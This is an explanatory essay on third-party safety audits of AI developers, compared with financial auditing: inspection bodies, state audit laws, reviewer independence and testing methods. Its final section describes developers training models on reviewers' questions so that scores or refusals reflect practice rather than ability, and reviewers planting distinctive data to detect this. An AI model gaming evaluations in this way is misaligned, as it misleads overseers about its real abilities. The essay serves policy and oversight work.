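All of these gaps can be repaired in principle, although laws can change faster than a profession can train its members.

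### An inspector for the reviewers

Several proposals would create a body like the PCAOB for AI. Under the plan by Brundage and colleagues, a non-profit would set standards for reviewers, with final approval from a government. It would accredit reviewers and withdraw accreditation after serious failures, and it could fine them or refer them for enforcement. It could check a reviewer's work by having a second team repeat the review with the same access.

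Such a body could fall under the influence of the industries it oversees. The proposal would therefore give many board seats to people from outside AI and auditing, and let several governments appoint and remove members. Raji and colleagues would also have the body decide whether reviewers must rotate and whether they may sell a developer other services.

There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work than those who were not. In another, inspections improved quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. Inspectors still find serious failures in many audits, so a similar body for AI would reduce bad reviews but not eliminate them.

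Governments have started by regulating who may audit AI. California now requires AI auditors to register with the state and is convening groups to develop standards, while Virginia has commissioned a study of licensing, the Transparency Coalition reports. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have large developers hire auditors licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

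A register shows who may carry out audits, but an inspector must read the auditors' work to judge how well they do it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The PCAOB could hardly inspect financial audits under the same limit.

### Correcting a number or delaying a model

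When an auditor finds the warranty liability $160,000 too low, the company can change the figure the same afternoon. But when a reviewer finds a safety judgement unsupported, the developer may have to delay a model. If the developer expects $2 billion of sales in the model's first year, a four-week delay postpones about $150 million of them. Executives will resist such a delay much harder than a change to the accounts, so the reviewer will face more pressure.

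Some accounting corrections are painful too, such as a large write-down of goodwill, which can wipe out a year's profit. And an AI developer has remedies besides delay. It can improve its filters or restrict the model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with the full version of Mythos 5.

Investors also notice a bad audit opinion, whereas a developer can usually release a model whatever its reviewer thinks. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments add consequences by requiring audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence.

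Auditors in the experiment on tax estimates pressed less for changes once the company had announced its profit, and a reviewer may likewise press less once a developer has announced a release date. Reviewers rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. An annual audit may come after the model's release.

An outside reviewer whose remedy is weaker than an auditor's can still reach the right answer, but the developer can more easily ignore that answer unless it has committed beforehand to what it will do about an adverse finding.

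### Would compulsory audits make developers accountable?

Raji and colleagues doubt that audits alone will hold the makers of algorithms to account. They surveyed audits in fields from finance to food safety and concluded that whether an audit achieves anything depends on how it is set up. If the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and controls access, and little happens afterwards, the audit may be no better than the company checking itself.

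One example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. The auditor it hired reviewed the documents for a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The Illinois audit avoids some of these faults because the auditor has a right to the evidence and the developer must publish a redacted report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Under the May text, an auditor who found material deviations had to include recommendations in the report, but the developer did not have to adopt them.

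The critics still want audits. Raji and colleagues favour trained and accredited auditors, a public register of results, and an oversight board. Much of their evidence concerns things an inspector can observe fairly directly, such as emissions or a dirty kitchen. Auditors may do worse when judging the chance of a catastrophe.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a developer could point to a clean but narrow report after an accident.

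Industry groups object for other reasons. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, told Illinois legislators that developers would face penalties for not complying even though these audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. It also complained that terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" were undefined. CCIA and SIIA (2026), also trade associations, raised practical objections to a Massachusetts bill that would start audits in January 2027, a year before Illinois. The industry is divided, however, as Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

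NetChoice is largely right about the present. Even a column in the accounting press, CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), observed that the law describes a profession that does not exist. But few people will train for a profession that has no customers. Brundage and colleagues point to consumer-product testing laboratories, which multiplied as demand for testing grew, partly because of regulation. They also think the industry could soon review every leading developer at the lower assurance levels.

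The shortage of auditors is therefore a good reason for a realistic start date and modest early claims, but a weak argument against ever requiring audits. Requiring them before there are enough auditors would encourage the superficial work that the critics expect.

### What AI reviewers can do that auditors cannot

A reviewer can run a model thousands of times on the same task, whereas an auditor can't run the year again to see whether 4% or 5% of the products fail. If the developer keeps old versions of the model, the reviewer can also test them years later with better tools. With 100 independent runs, a measured success rate of 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. With 10,000 runs, the uncertainty falls to about one point. Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance, so they don't make up for poor elicitation.

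A reviewer of an AI developer can also test the model directly, which an auditor cannot do with an asset such as goodwill. With enough access, the reviewer can switch off the model's safeguards, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, or study its internal calculations. As of January 2026, developers had rarely allowed the deeper kinds of access, and most reviewers could only send questions and read the answers.

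Several reviewers can test the same model at once, whereas a company normally has one auditor. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The gain is much smaller if all three try the same well-known attacks.

Overlapping reviews would also show how far the conclusions depend on the reviewer. A study that Raji and colleagues cite found that food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, but as competitors they are not independent reviewers.

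These advantages depend on the developer's cooperation. If it updates the model halfway through a review, the reviewer can't combine the earlier and later results. If it trains the next model on the reviewer's questions, a good score may reflect memory instead of ability, or a refusal may reflect practice on those requests. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers promise not to do this without the reviewer's consent. They also suggest that reviewers plant distinctive data in their tests so they can detect a broken promise later.
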